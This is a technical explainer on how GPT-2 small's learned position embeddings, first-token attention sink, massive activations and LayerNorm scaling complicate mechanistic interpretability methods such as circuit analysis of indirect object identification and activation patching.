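# Architectural quirks of GPT-2 small that complicate mechanistic analysis

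## What GPT-2 small computes and what an analyst assumes about it

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models that OpenAI published in 2019. Given some text, it assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It is long obsolete for generating text, but it is still a standard subject of study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained neural network's outputs from its weights and internal activations. Researchers use it because its weights are public, it runs on an ordinary computer, and earlier work has already analyzed parts of it.

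Four properties of GPT-2 small make mechanistic analysis harder than it looks. The model marks each position in the text with its own trained vector. It builds up very large activations at the first token, which then draws much of the attention. Its activation vectors concentrate in a few directions, and it repeatedly divides its internal vectors by their own standard deviation. Each property breaks an assumption that analysts often make without stating it, and this is easiest to see from the model's arithmetic.

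### From token to prediction

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2 as OpenAI's earlier GPT transformer with a few changes: layer normalisation moved to the input of each sub-block, one more normalisation added at the end, the context doubled to 1,024 tokens and the vocabulary enlarged to 50,257. OpenAI trained it on about 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The report lists 117 million parameters for the smallest model, and older papers repeat the figure, but OpenAI later attributed it to a counting error and corrected it to 124 million. The online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives the exact total as 124,439,808, split roughly as follows.

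| Component | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 50,257 × 768 | 38.6 million |
| Position embedding | 1,024 × 768 | 0.79 million |
| Attention | 12 layers of 12 heads, head width 64 | 28.3 million |
| MLPs | 12 layers, hidden width 3,072 | 56.7 million |
| LayerNorms | 25, each with two vectors of 768 | 0.04 million |
| Unembedding | same table as the token embedding | 0 |

The tokenizer, a program that splits text into vocabulary entries, turns the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into 14 tokens. Most tokens include the space before the word, so a word at the start of a prompt is a different token from the same word later on. For example, "Hello" is entry 15496 without the space and 18435 with it, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page. On the same page, entry 50256, the end-of-text token, marks both the beginning and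 the end of a sequence.

The last token of the prompt, " to", sits at position 13, counting from 0. The model looks up two vectors of 768 numbers and adds them:

$$x_i^{(0)} = W_E[t_i] + W_P[i]$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $W_E$ is the table of token embeddings, and $W_P$ is the table of learned absolute position embeddings, with one row for each of the 1,024 positions. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, which holds a 768-dimensional vector at each position. Every later component adds its output to this vector.

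Twelve layers follow. Each has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither block receives the residual stream as it stands. Each receives a copy that has passed through LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + b, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{768}\textstyle\sum_k (x_k - \mu(x))^2 + 10^{-5}}$$

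LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu(x)$ of the 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, then multiplies by a learned scale $g$ and adds a learned bias $b$, coordinate by coordinate. The divisor $\sigma(x)$ is called the LayerNorm scale. The model computes it afresh at every position of every input instead of learning it during training.

Write $u_j$ for the normalised vector at position $j$. Each attention head turns it into three vectors of 64 numbers, by three learned linear maps with biases: a query $q_j = W_Q u_j + b_Q$, a key $k_j = W_K u_j + b_K$ and a value $v_j = W_V u_j + b_V$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ scores how well the two match. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns them into attention weights:

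$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The weights for one query are never negative and always sum to 1. A head has no way to attend to nothing. Position 0, which has no predecessors, always gives itself a weight of exactly 1. The head then averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to 768 numbers:

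$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Each head's attention weights sum to 1, so averaging the value vectors leaves the value bias $b_V$ unchanged, and the head adds the constant vector $W_O b_V$ at every position regardless of its attention pattern.

The twelve heads of a layer add their outputs to the residual stream, together with one bias vector for the layer. The MLP takes a newly normalised copy of the result, expands it to 3,072 numbers, applies GELU (a smooth relative of the function that sets negative numbers to zero), shrinks it back to 768 and adds that too. After the twelfth layer a final LayerNorm follows, and the model multiplies by the token embedding table:

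$$\text{logits}_i = W_E\, \mathrm{LN}_f\big(x_i^{(12)}\big)$$

GPT-2 small computes one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries, and a final softmax converts these to probabilities. The unembedding, which maps the residual stream to the logits, is "tied" to the embedding, meaning that both use the matrix $W_E$. For example, the logit of " Mary" at position 13 is the dot product of the normalised final vector at that position with the same row of $W_E$ that embedded " Mary" at position 1. OpenAI's original code, a copy of which is on DagsHub, performs these steps in this order.

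### The residual stream as a sum

Since every block only adds, one can write out the final residual stream in full:

$$x_i^{(12)} = W_E[t_i] + W_P[i] + \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} \Big( \sum_{h=0}^{11} a_i^{(\ell,h)} + b_O^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)} \Big)$$

where $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $b_O^{(\ell)}$ the bias of that attention block and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ the output of its MLP. Most of the field's vocabulary starts from this sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, argued for treating the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and through which all the layers exchange information. Programmers usually implement attention by stacking the results of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix; Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into a block per head and showed that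 the heads then work independently and simply add up. They also split each head into two separable parts. The queries and keys settle which positions the head takes information from, and the product $W_O W_V$ settles what it takes and how it writes it at the destination.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" derives this for toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and it leaves out biases and LayerNorm. Leaving out biases is harmless because one can fold them into the weights. The paper justifies leaving out LayerNorm on the grounds that one can merge it into neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That scaling is $\sigma(x)$, which GPT-2 small computes in each of its 25 LayerNorms.

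### Circuits and features

In a circuit analysis, researchers look for the components that produce one behaviour and try to work out what each does. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treated the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and whose edges are the connections between them. They defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), which in the sentence above means completing it with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

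Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others carry that signal to the last position, where it makes a third group, the name mover heads, attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. With every head outside the circuit switched off, the 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. The circuit did worse on a harder test. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that opened a gap of up to 3.09 logits, nearly the whole effect. They also left the MLPs intact, though the model cannot do the task without the eleven MLPs after the first. The circuit explains how information about names and positions moves between tokens, but much of what happens within a position stays unexplained.

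Feature analysis starts from the activations and asks what they represent. A feature is a direction in activation space that goes with some recognisable property of the text, say that a token is a first name. To find features, researchers commonly train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$:

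$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Training rewards an accurate $\hat{x}$ and penalises the use of many entries at once, so only a few of the coefficients $f_j$ are nonzero for any one token. Researchers hope that each entry, also called a latent, then stands for one thing a person can name. Researchers at Anthropic, who publish their interpretability papers in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, used the method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and others have since applied it to GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits the model's sparse features on the IOI task. The paper's reasons for choosing the task also show why researchers still use this old model: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and an existing circuit is available for comparison.

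### Ablation and activation patching

Analysts usually test hypotheses from both kinds of analysis by intervening in the forward pass. In ablation, they remove a component's output and measure how much worse the model performs. Something must replace that output, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes zero, mean, random and resample ablation by what the replacement is. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as if it were a bias, and zeroing removes that average along with the information. Wang and colleagues instead replaced outputs with their mean over similar sentences. This removes the information that varies between sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, while preserving the fact that the head is passing on a name.

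Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on interpretability for non-experts, describes a basic experiment with two prompts and three forward passes. The analyst runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, runs "The Colosseum is in" for comparison, and then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one saved activation in place of its own. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt names. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this method to zero or mean ablation because a well-chosen pair of prompts differs only in what the analyst is studying, and because the patched model usually stays closer to states it would reach without intervention. But patching finds only components that handle the difference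 between the two prompts, so it would miss a component that registers only that the answer should be a place.

The direction of the patch also matters. A clean prompt produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt does not. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the activations they replace are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that the two tests can give different results. If a component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough to restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone does not break it.

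When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. An analyst who ran only that ablation would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

### Four working assumptions

The methods above rely on simplifying assumptions that are reasonable for a first look at a transformer. Four of these assumptions fail in GPT-2 small in ways that can change a result.

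An analyst who has written the final residual stream as a sum will want to split the logits the same way, assigning a share to each head and MLP. Elhage and colleagues' framework lends itself to this, and Wang and colleagues did a version of it by taking dot products between head outputs and the unembedding vectors of the two names. They noted that the final LayerNorm leaves these products wrongly scaled, and that the corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar plots. The contributions don't strictly add up, because LayerNorm's divisor depends on the whole residual stream and so changes when any one contribution changes.

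Averaging activations over many prompts, or copying them from one prompt to another, assumes that a given token position plays the same role in each prompt. Wang and colleagues used only one-token words so that their sentences lined up, and averaged only within a template so that each position always had the same grammatical role. They also tested patching with shifted positions, by putting longer prefixes in front of the sentences that supplied the patched signal while keeping the distance between the two mentions of the subject the same. The logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after. This suggests that the shift mattered little for that one signal in that one circuit. In general, though, learned absolute position embeddings violate the assumption that token positions are comparable, because the same word enters layer 0 as a different vector at each position.

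Attention patterns are the easiest part of a transformer to look at, but a large weight $A_{ij}$ does not always show that information flows from position $j$ to position $i$. The weight sets only how much of the value vector $v_j$ enters the average, and $v_j$ may hold little of interest. For the name movers, weight is a good guide, because the more weight such a head put on a name, the more strongly it wrote that name to the output, with a correlation above 0.81. It is a poor guide at position 0, an attention sink where many heads send most of their weight whatever the first token is. Head 5.8 (layer 5, head 8), a minor member of the same circuit as the name movers, gives its largest weight to the start token and less than 0.1 to the token that matters for the task.

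Feature work depends on comparing directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Analysts take a high value as a sign that two activations or features are related, and a strongly negative one as a sign of opposition. Elhage and colleagues, for example, read very negative similarities between the input and output weights of some MLP neurons as a hint that these neurons erase information from the residual stream. These interpretations assume that unrelated vectors have a similarity near zero. Anisotropy, the crowding of activations into a few directions, violates this assumption in GPT-2 small, where even the activations of unrelated tokens can score high.

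## Designing prompts around learned absolute positions

Choosing a prompt for GPT-2 small also fixes the position of every token in it. The model adds row $i$ of $W_P$ to the embedding of the token at position $i$, so putting one extra token in front of the IOI prompt changes the layer 0 input for all fourteen original tokens. How much this affects a result depends on the structure of the rows of $W_P$ and on how attention heads use them.

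### The 1,024 position vectors

A single coordinate could number GPT-2 small's 1,024 positions, leaving the other 767 for the token, and the trained position table is nearly as compact. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions account for about 90% of the variance among the table's rows. Plotted in those three dimensions, the rows form a helix, with position increasing along the curve. Yedidia compared nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and only the largest lacked a clear helix.

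Token embeddings lie mostly outside these three dimensions, so adding a position vector to a token vector works almost like storing the two side by side. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, put the highest cosine similarity between any token vector and any position vector at 0.15. Gibson also measured the lengths of the position vectors and found only moderate variation after the first hundred positions. This matters because of LayerNorm. Leaving constants aside, the token's share of the normalised vector is

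$$\frac{W_E[t]}{\lVert W_E[t] + W_P[i]\rVert} \approx \frac{W_E[t]}{\sqrt{\lVert W_E[t]\rVert^2 + C^2}}$$

where the approximation treats the two vectors as perpendicular and every position vector as having the same length $C$. The position $i$ then drops out, and a token looks much the same to layer 0 wherever it stands.

Most circuit prompts fall within the first hundred positions, where the approximation is worst. Yedidia's helix is irregular at that end. Leaving out the first hundred rows removed the irregularity and raised the share of variance that three dimensions capture. A separate plot of those hundred rows showed them spaced further apart than later ones. A one-token shift near the start of the context may therefore change a token's input vector more than the same shift at position 500.

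Other models with learned position tables have a similar structure. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, examined twelve versions of BERT and ALBERT. Half the variance of the position vectors lay in 1.4% to 5.5% of the principal components, compared with roughly 19% to 30% for word vectors. The leading components came in pairs resembling a sine and a cosine. The top three captured only 23% to 50% of the variance, so GPT-2 small's table is unusually concentrated. Wennberg and Henter point out that PCA can give only an upper bound on dimension, because it fits flat subspaces. A helix, for example, is a one-dimensional curve but spans three dimensions.

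Positions 0 and 1023 don't fit the curve. Wennberg and Henter also saw outliers at both ends of the position tables in BERT and ALBERT, and attributed them to the special tokens that always occupy those positions. When the same token always occupies a position, training determines only the sum of the token and position vectors, so the split between them is arbitrary. GPT-2 reserves no token for position 1023, so its last row needs another explanation. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) suspect undertraining. A training sequence has 1,024 tokens, so position 1023 has no next token to predict. No earlier position can attend to it either, so no training signal from prediction would reach that row. Analysts should therefore avoid using position 1023 in prompts. Position 0 has an exceptionally high variance across its coordinates,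 which Kamoda and colleagues connect with the attention sink.

### Splitting an attention score by token and position

In layer 0 the residual stream is still just a token vector plus a position vector, so one can expand the attention score exactly. Write $e_i$ for the token vector at position $i$, $p_i$ for the position vector and $\sigma_i$ for the LayerNorm scale of their sum. After merging LayerNorm's fixed parts into the neighbouring weights, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

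$$q_i \cdot k_j = \frac{(e_i + p_i)^\top M\,(e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{c^\top (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j} + \text{a constant in } j$$

Here $M$ combines the head's query and key maps, and the vector $c$ comes from the query bias. The softmax over $j$ cancels the constant, so the key bias has no effect on attention. Multiplying out the rest gives six terms, which Kamoda and colleagues computed from GPT-2 small's weights without running a prompt.

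| Term | Depends on | Behaviour in layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i^\top M e_j$ | both tokens | high for word fragments that belong together, or for identical tokens, depending on the head |
| $p_i^\top M p_j$ | both positions | wavy, and high for nearby positions |
| $e_i^\top M p_j$ | current token, earlier position | small contribution |
| $p_i^\top M e_j$ | current position, earlier token | small contribution |
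| $c^\top e_j$ | earlier token | large contribution, tending to favour rare tokens |
| $c^\top p_j$ | earlier position | rises roughly in a straight line with $j$ |

The two purely positional terms together favour recent tokens. For a query at position 500, applying the softmax to their sum puts most of the weight on the last few positions, and the waves almost disappear. GPT-2 small learned this bias toward nearby text, whereas some later architectures build it in.

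Heads differ in how much position determines their attention. In head 0.7, the token term links fragments of words and names. For the fragment "iens", the highest-scoring of the 50,257 vocabulary entries is " sap", which completes "sapiens". On web text, this head's average attention at position 500 resembled the prediction from the position terms. Head 0.1 instead attended mostly to the current token, contrary to the prediction from its position terms. Its token term ranges from about −50 to above 100 and strongly favours identical tokens, while its position-position term stays between about −40 and 0. Moving a word is therefore a sensible test for a head like 0.7, but changing the word matters more for 0.1.

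The separation is incomplete because the divisors $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ depend jointly on token and position, so even the token-token term changes somewhat when the prompt shifts to different positions. The expansion into these terms is also exact only in layer 0, because the residual stream entering later layers includes the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs.

### How a head finds the previous token

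Many circuits need a head that attends to the token just before the current one. GPT-2 small has no input that means "one back", only the absolute vectors. A helix offers a way to get relative positions out of them. Suppose the circular part of row $i$ is $(r\cos\omega i,\ r\sin\omega i)$, and the head's matrix $M$ rotates this plane by the angle $\omega k$. The position-position score before LayerNorm's division is then

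$$p_i^\top M p_j = r^2 \cos\big(\omega(i - j - k)\big)$$

This depends only on the distance $i - j$ and peaks at $j = i - k$. With one fixed matrix, an attention head can therefore attend $k$ tokens back from any position in the context.

A cosine is flat at its peak. If one turn of the helix took 500 positions, the score for the intended token would exceed its neighbour's by less than 0.01% of the maximum, and other content in the residual stream would easily outweigh the difference. A rotation by a quarter turn works better because it puts the steep part of the curve at the current position, where each step forward adds about 1.3% of the maximum. Scores then rise with $j$, but the causal mask removes everything after position $i$, so the current token scores highest. The head can attend to the previous token instead by giving a low score to any token that matches the current one.

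In GPT-2 small's early previous-token heads, such as 2.2 and 3.3, raw scores climb towards the current token and then dip at it. If a prompt contains the same token twice in a row, the dip lowers the scores of both copies, so the head may miss the previous token. Head 4.11 attends to the previous token far more cleanly, and its raw scores peak exactly there. It appears to combine what the earlier, messier heads have written to the residual stream.

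The model gets information about token order from the causal mask as well as from the rows of $W_P$. Averaging the rows in blocks of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share a vector, barely changes the pattern of 4.11, and the model still copies words in the right order. This is possible because a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens produces a different average at each position, and later heads can use the difference. Changing only the position vectors therefore doesn't fully move a prompt to a new position.

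### Why the table forms a helix

Yedidia left the shape unexplained, and readers of the post proposed several causes. One was the rotation just described, which lets a head look back a fixed distance with a single matrix. Another reader objected that a straight line would also allow this, through a constant shift instead of a rotation. But a line would store position partly in the length of the vector, which LayerNorm removes. A line of 1,024 well-separated points would also extend far from the origin, while a curve of the same length can stay close to it. Readers also suggested that a penalty on large weights during training favours compact shapes. Gibson's nearly constant lengths are compatible with every explanation that keeps the vectors close to the origin, so they don't help to choose between them.

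Song and Zhong (2024) proved in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* that if the dot products between position vectors change smoothly with position, a few slow waves must describe those products well, which accounts for a low-dimensional spiral. The proof doesn't explain why the products are smooth, which Song and Zhong attribute to natural language. They report that a small transformer they trained on addition developed discontinuous position patterns instead. The contrast is suggestive, but the two models also differed in size and in many other ways.

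None of these explanations is established. The arguments rest mostly on geometry and on models that were already trained, and settling the question would require training runs that differ only in the suspected cause. For prompt design, the shape matters more than its origin.

### Position in the deeper layers

Beyond layer 0 one can no longer subtract $W_P[i]$ and expect to remove position, because heads and MLPs have transformed it. Song and Zhong estimate it from averages instead. They run many text sequences and, at each layer, split the residual stream of sequence $c$ at position $t$ into four parts:

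$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average over all sequences and positions. The position mean $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over sequences at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context mean $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions within sequence $c$, minus $\mu$. The remainder is what is left after subtracting all three.

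Suppose a single coordinate has the values 4 and 10 at two positions in one sequence, and 2 and 4 at the same positions in another. Relative to the global mean of 5, the position means are −2 and 2, and the context means are 2 and −2. The value 10 is the sum of the global mean (5), its position mean (2), its context mean (2) and a remainder of 1.

In GPT-2 small, the position means trace a smooth spiral, and at most layers they are distinguishable from noise in about 9 to 15 dimensions. They are nearly perpendicular to the context means, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05 on web text. Song and Zhong divided the largest singular value of the position means by that of the full set of centred activations, which compares the strongest direction in each. On web text, this ratio was at least 0.97 through the first eight layers, then fell to 0.48 by the input of layer 11 and to 0.075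 at the model's last layer. The strongest direction in the activations is therefore largely about position for most of the model's depth, though the ratio does not measure how much of the total information is positional. Song and Zhong excluded the first token because it distorted their measurements, and they used sequences of 512 tokens, so the figures do not cover position 0 or the second half of the context window.

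In an ablation, replacing an activation with its average over many prompts at the same position keeps $\mu + \mathrm{pos}_t$ and removes most of what is particular to each prompt. An average over both prompts and positions keeps only $\mu$, so using it removes position along with content. An analyst may then conclude that a head handles content when the effect came from removing position information. Patching from position $t$ into position $s$ also introduces a position error, the difference $\mathrm{pos}_t - \mathrm{pos}_s$. Subtracting the source's position mean and adding the target's removes the average part of that error, but not the interactions between position and content. Those end up in the decomposition's remainder, which Song and Zhong note is not negligible.

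They also used the split to decompose attention scores at every layer, counting the context mean and the remainder together as content. Among the heads they examined, the position-position part dominated in those that attend to neighbouring tokens, while the content-content part dominated in those that attend to an earlier copy of the current token or to the token after that copy. Across the whole model, the position part alone peaked at the current token for over 80% of positions in more than 43% of heads. A large minority of heads are thus biased towards recent text regardless of its content.

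### Templates and position signals in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues' work on the IOI circuit shows how prompt design can control for position. They generated their sentences from 15 templates and computed the ablation means separately for each template. For these means they used sentences with three different names, such as one in which Mary and John go to the store and Sarah gives the drink. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the model needs to do the task.

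Wang and colleagues also identified each component by head and position together. The 26 heads, at the positions where they matter, make up only 1.1% of all such pairs. In the example prompt, without an end-of-text token in front, the chain runs as follows:

- At position 4 (" went"), previous-token heads store the fact that " John" came just before.
- At position 9 (the second " John"), duplicate token heads attend back to the first " John" at position 3, and induction heads attend to position 4, using what the previous-token heads stored there. Both record that the name is a repeat.
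- At position 13 (the final " to"), S-inhibition heads, so named because they suppress attention to the subject, attend to position 9 and pass the record on to the name movers.

The record could take the form "avoid the name John" or "avoid the place where the repeated name first stood". Wang and colleagues called these the token signal and the position signal, and separated them by patching the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Two names are enough to build every combination. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, or *MIB* (2025), uses the same coding in a causal model that predicts the logit difference, with 1 for an unchanged signal and −1 for an inverted one:

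| Sentence that supplies the activation | Position signal | Token signal |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went …, John gave … | 1 | 1 |
| When John and Mary went …, John gave … | −1 | 1 |
| When John and Mary went …, Mary gave … | 1 | −1 |
| When Mary and John went …, Mary gave … | −1 | −1 |

Together, the two signals accounted for the whole average difference in the name movers' attention to the two names, and position mattered more. Wang and colleagues then traced the position signal to the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching these heads from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

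So a circuit that seems to be about names works largely by pointing to a position, probably a relative one. As the previous section described, patching in signals from sentences with extra text in front barely changed the logit difference. If the signal had encoded an absolute position, such as position 3, a source sentence shifted by a longer prefix would have pointed the name movers to the wrong token. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the duplicate token heads copy information from the position embeddings, but did not check the weights. A plain copy of an absolute position would be hard to reconcile with the shift result, unless a later head converts it into a distance.

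Relying on templates narrows the range of evidence. Wang and colleagues found the circuit in short sentences that mention the subject twice and the indirect object once. When they added a sentence that repeated the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"), the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. As a control, they used the subject's name in the added sentence instead. These prompts had the same extra length but an error rate of 0.4%, so the failure came from repeating the indirect object rather than from the shift in position.

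### Automatic circuit discovery, one position at a time

Wang and colleagues tracked positions by hand. Automated methods often discard them. Edge attribution patching, for example, scores every connection between components by a linear estimate:

$$g(e) \approx (z_u^{*} - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of the sending component $u$ on the original prompt, $z_u^{*}$ is its output on an altered prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the chosen score, such as the logit difference, at the input of the receiving component $v$. The estimate takes little compute because the gradients for all the edges come from one backward pass. Researchers then usually add up each edge's scores over all token positions.

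In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identified two errors that come from summing an edge's scores across positions. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another totals 5 and is left out of the circuit, though it matters a great deal at both. An edge that scores 10 at each of 14 positions totals 140 and outranks an edge that scores 100 at the one position where it matters.

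Comparing rankings of GPT-2 small's edges on the IOI task with and without each error shows how common these errors are. Cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings by a single method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. The figures for overestimation were 17.5% and 3.6%. Among the top 10% of edges, each error still changed about 12%. Roughly one in six of the top 1% of edges therefore depends on how the analyst treats position, even in prompts as regular as these.

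Haklay and colleagues instead score each edge separately at each position. They also add edges between positions, by estimating the effect of replacing a single query, key or value inside a head. This makes the graph much larger, with about 590,000 edges on average for IOI prompts in which the indirect object comes first. But the resulting circuits are smaller, because they can include an edge at one position without including it at every other. On a task where the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, these circuits were as faithful as circuits that don't distinguish positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

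Adding up scores across prompts is easy if every prompt has the same number of tokens in the same roles. For less regular text, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, an ordered list of spans such as first name, first action, repeated name and second action. "War" and "Black Plague" can fill the same slot despite their different lengths. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages them over prompts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write and apply the schemas. When it was given hints about which tokens influenced GPT-2 small most, the circuits found with its schemas were about as faithful as those found with human-written ones.

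A schema requires every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyse IOI prompts separately according to which name came first. A single schema for both orders would have put the two names in one span and mixed their signals. Schemas align only the roles, so if one prompt's event name is a token longer than another's, every later word still receives a different row of $W_P$. Averaging hides any effect of this shift, so it has to be tested for directly.

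### The shift test

The test is to move a prompt by $k$ positions, repeat the patching and compare the results. In the IOI prompt with an end-of-text token in front, that token occupies position 0 and the sentence occupies positions 1 to 14. Position 0 has a peculiar role in the model, so the end-of-text token stays there and only the sentence moves, to positions $1+k$ to $14+k$.

The analyst can move it in two ways. The first is to pass shifted position numbers to the model directly. This leaves the tokens unchanged but creates a jump from position 0 to $1+k$ that never occurred in training. It also makes the position vectors conflict with the order information from the causal mask, since each token still has the same number of predecessors. The second is to insert $k$ tokens of neutral filler. This resembles ordinary text, but the filler adds content and gives heads more tokens to attend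 to. Running both is worthwhile because they have different side effects.

At each shift the analyst repeats the clean, corrupted and patched runs, all with the same $k$. With $D$ for the logit difference, the share of the behaviour that the patch restores is

$$R(k) = \frac{D_{\text{patched}}(k) - D_{\text{corrupted}}(k)}{D_{\text{clean}}(k) - D_{\text{corrupted}}(k)}$$

Reasonable shifts would be 0, 1, 2, 10, 50, 200 and 800, with small steps where the position vectors differ most. The analyst should check $D_{\text{clean}}(k)$ first, because if the model has stopped doing the task, the denominator shrinks and $R(k)$ becomes unstable. Comparing $R$ between random halves of the prompt set at one fixed $k$ shows how much it varies by chance.

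Suppose patching a head restores 0.60 of the behaviour at $k=0$ and 0.40 at $k=200$, while random halves differ by 0.03. The effect then depends on the prompt's position, and a claim based on $k=0$ alone was too general. This does not show that the head itself uses positional information. An upstream head may attend differently after the shift, the LayerNorm scale may have changed, or another head may now produce part of the effect. If the change appears only with filler, the filler's content is a more likely cause than position.

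The analyst can find where the dependence on absolute position enters by patching activations from the unshifted run into the shifted one, one component at a time. If the behaviour survives, the patched signal does not rely on a fixed absolute position. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test with their longer prefixes.

An unchanged $R(k)$ supports the result for the shifts and templates tested. The circuit could still depend on position, because a shift preserves the distances between tokens in the sentence. A head that always attends six tokens back would pass this test. To detect such a head, the analyst has to change the distance between the two mentions of the subject, for example by lengthening the clause between them, and swap the order of the names.

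The possible shifts are also limited because $W_P$ has no row 1024, so the model can't process a token at that position. For this 14-token sentence the largest possible shift is 1,009, or 1,008 if one avoids the poorly trained last row. One could extend the helix to create more rows, but the test would then use vectors that were absent from training. Models with rotary embeddings don't have this limit because they encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of looking it up in a table. For GPT-2 small, a claim that a circuit works at any position can cover only the positions in the table.

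## Handling the first token and its very large activations

The shift test keeps the end-of-text token at position 0 because activations there are much larger than anywhere else in the prompt, whichever token comes first. They are so large that this one position can determine an average, a principal component or a training loss. An analyst therefore has to decide which token to put at position 0 and whether to include that position in the analysis.

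### One coordinate near 3,000

After the first few layers of GPT-2 small, coordinate 447 of the residual stream at position 0 has a value of about 3,000. Activations at later positions are typically about two orders of magnitude smaller. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median in the same layer. The paper reports massive activations in many models. In some models they also occur at the first full stop or line break, but in GPT-2 the paper reports them only at the first token.

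Most of the first token's value of 3,000 in coordinate 447 comes from the MLP in layer 2, where a few hidden units with large output weights push the coordinate up. The MLP applies the same weights at every position, so the coordinate also rises at ordinary tokens, though far less.

Signs of the first token's very large activations already appear in layer 0. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, passed the position vector for position 0 through the first MLP and added the original vector back. Coordinates 138, 378 and 447 of the result each lay more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. This calculation leaves out LayerNorm and attention. With both included, the position's contribution to the output of layer 0 still pointed in a similar direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.76 to the simplified version.

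The first token's position triggers this behaviour, rather than the word itself. When Ran-Milo and colleagues set the token's embedding to zero, the attention sink remained, but it almost disappeared when they gave the token its neighbour's position vector. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) fed every entry in GPT-2's vocabulary to the model as a one-token prompt. The average norm (length) of the residual-stream vector was very high in the middle layers and much lower at both ends. They name GPT-2 Large as their model, but the twelve blocks they describe match GPT-2 small, so it is unclear which size they measured.

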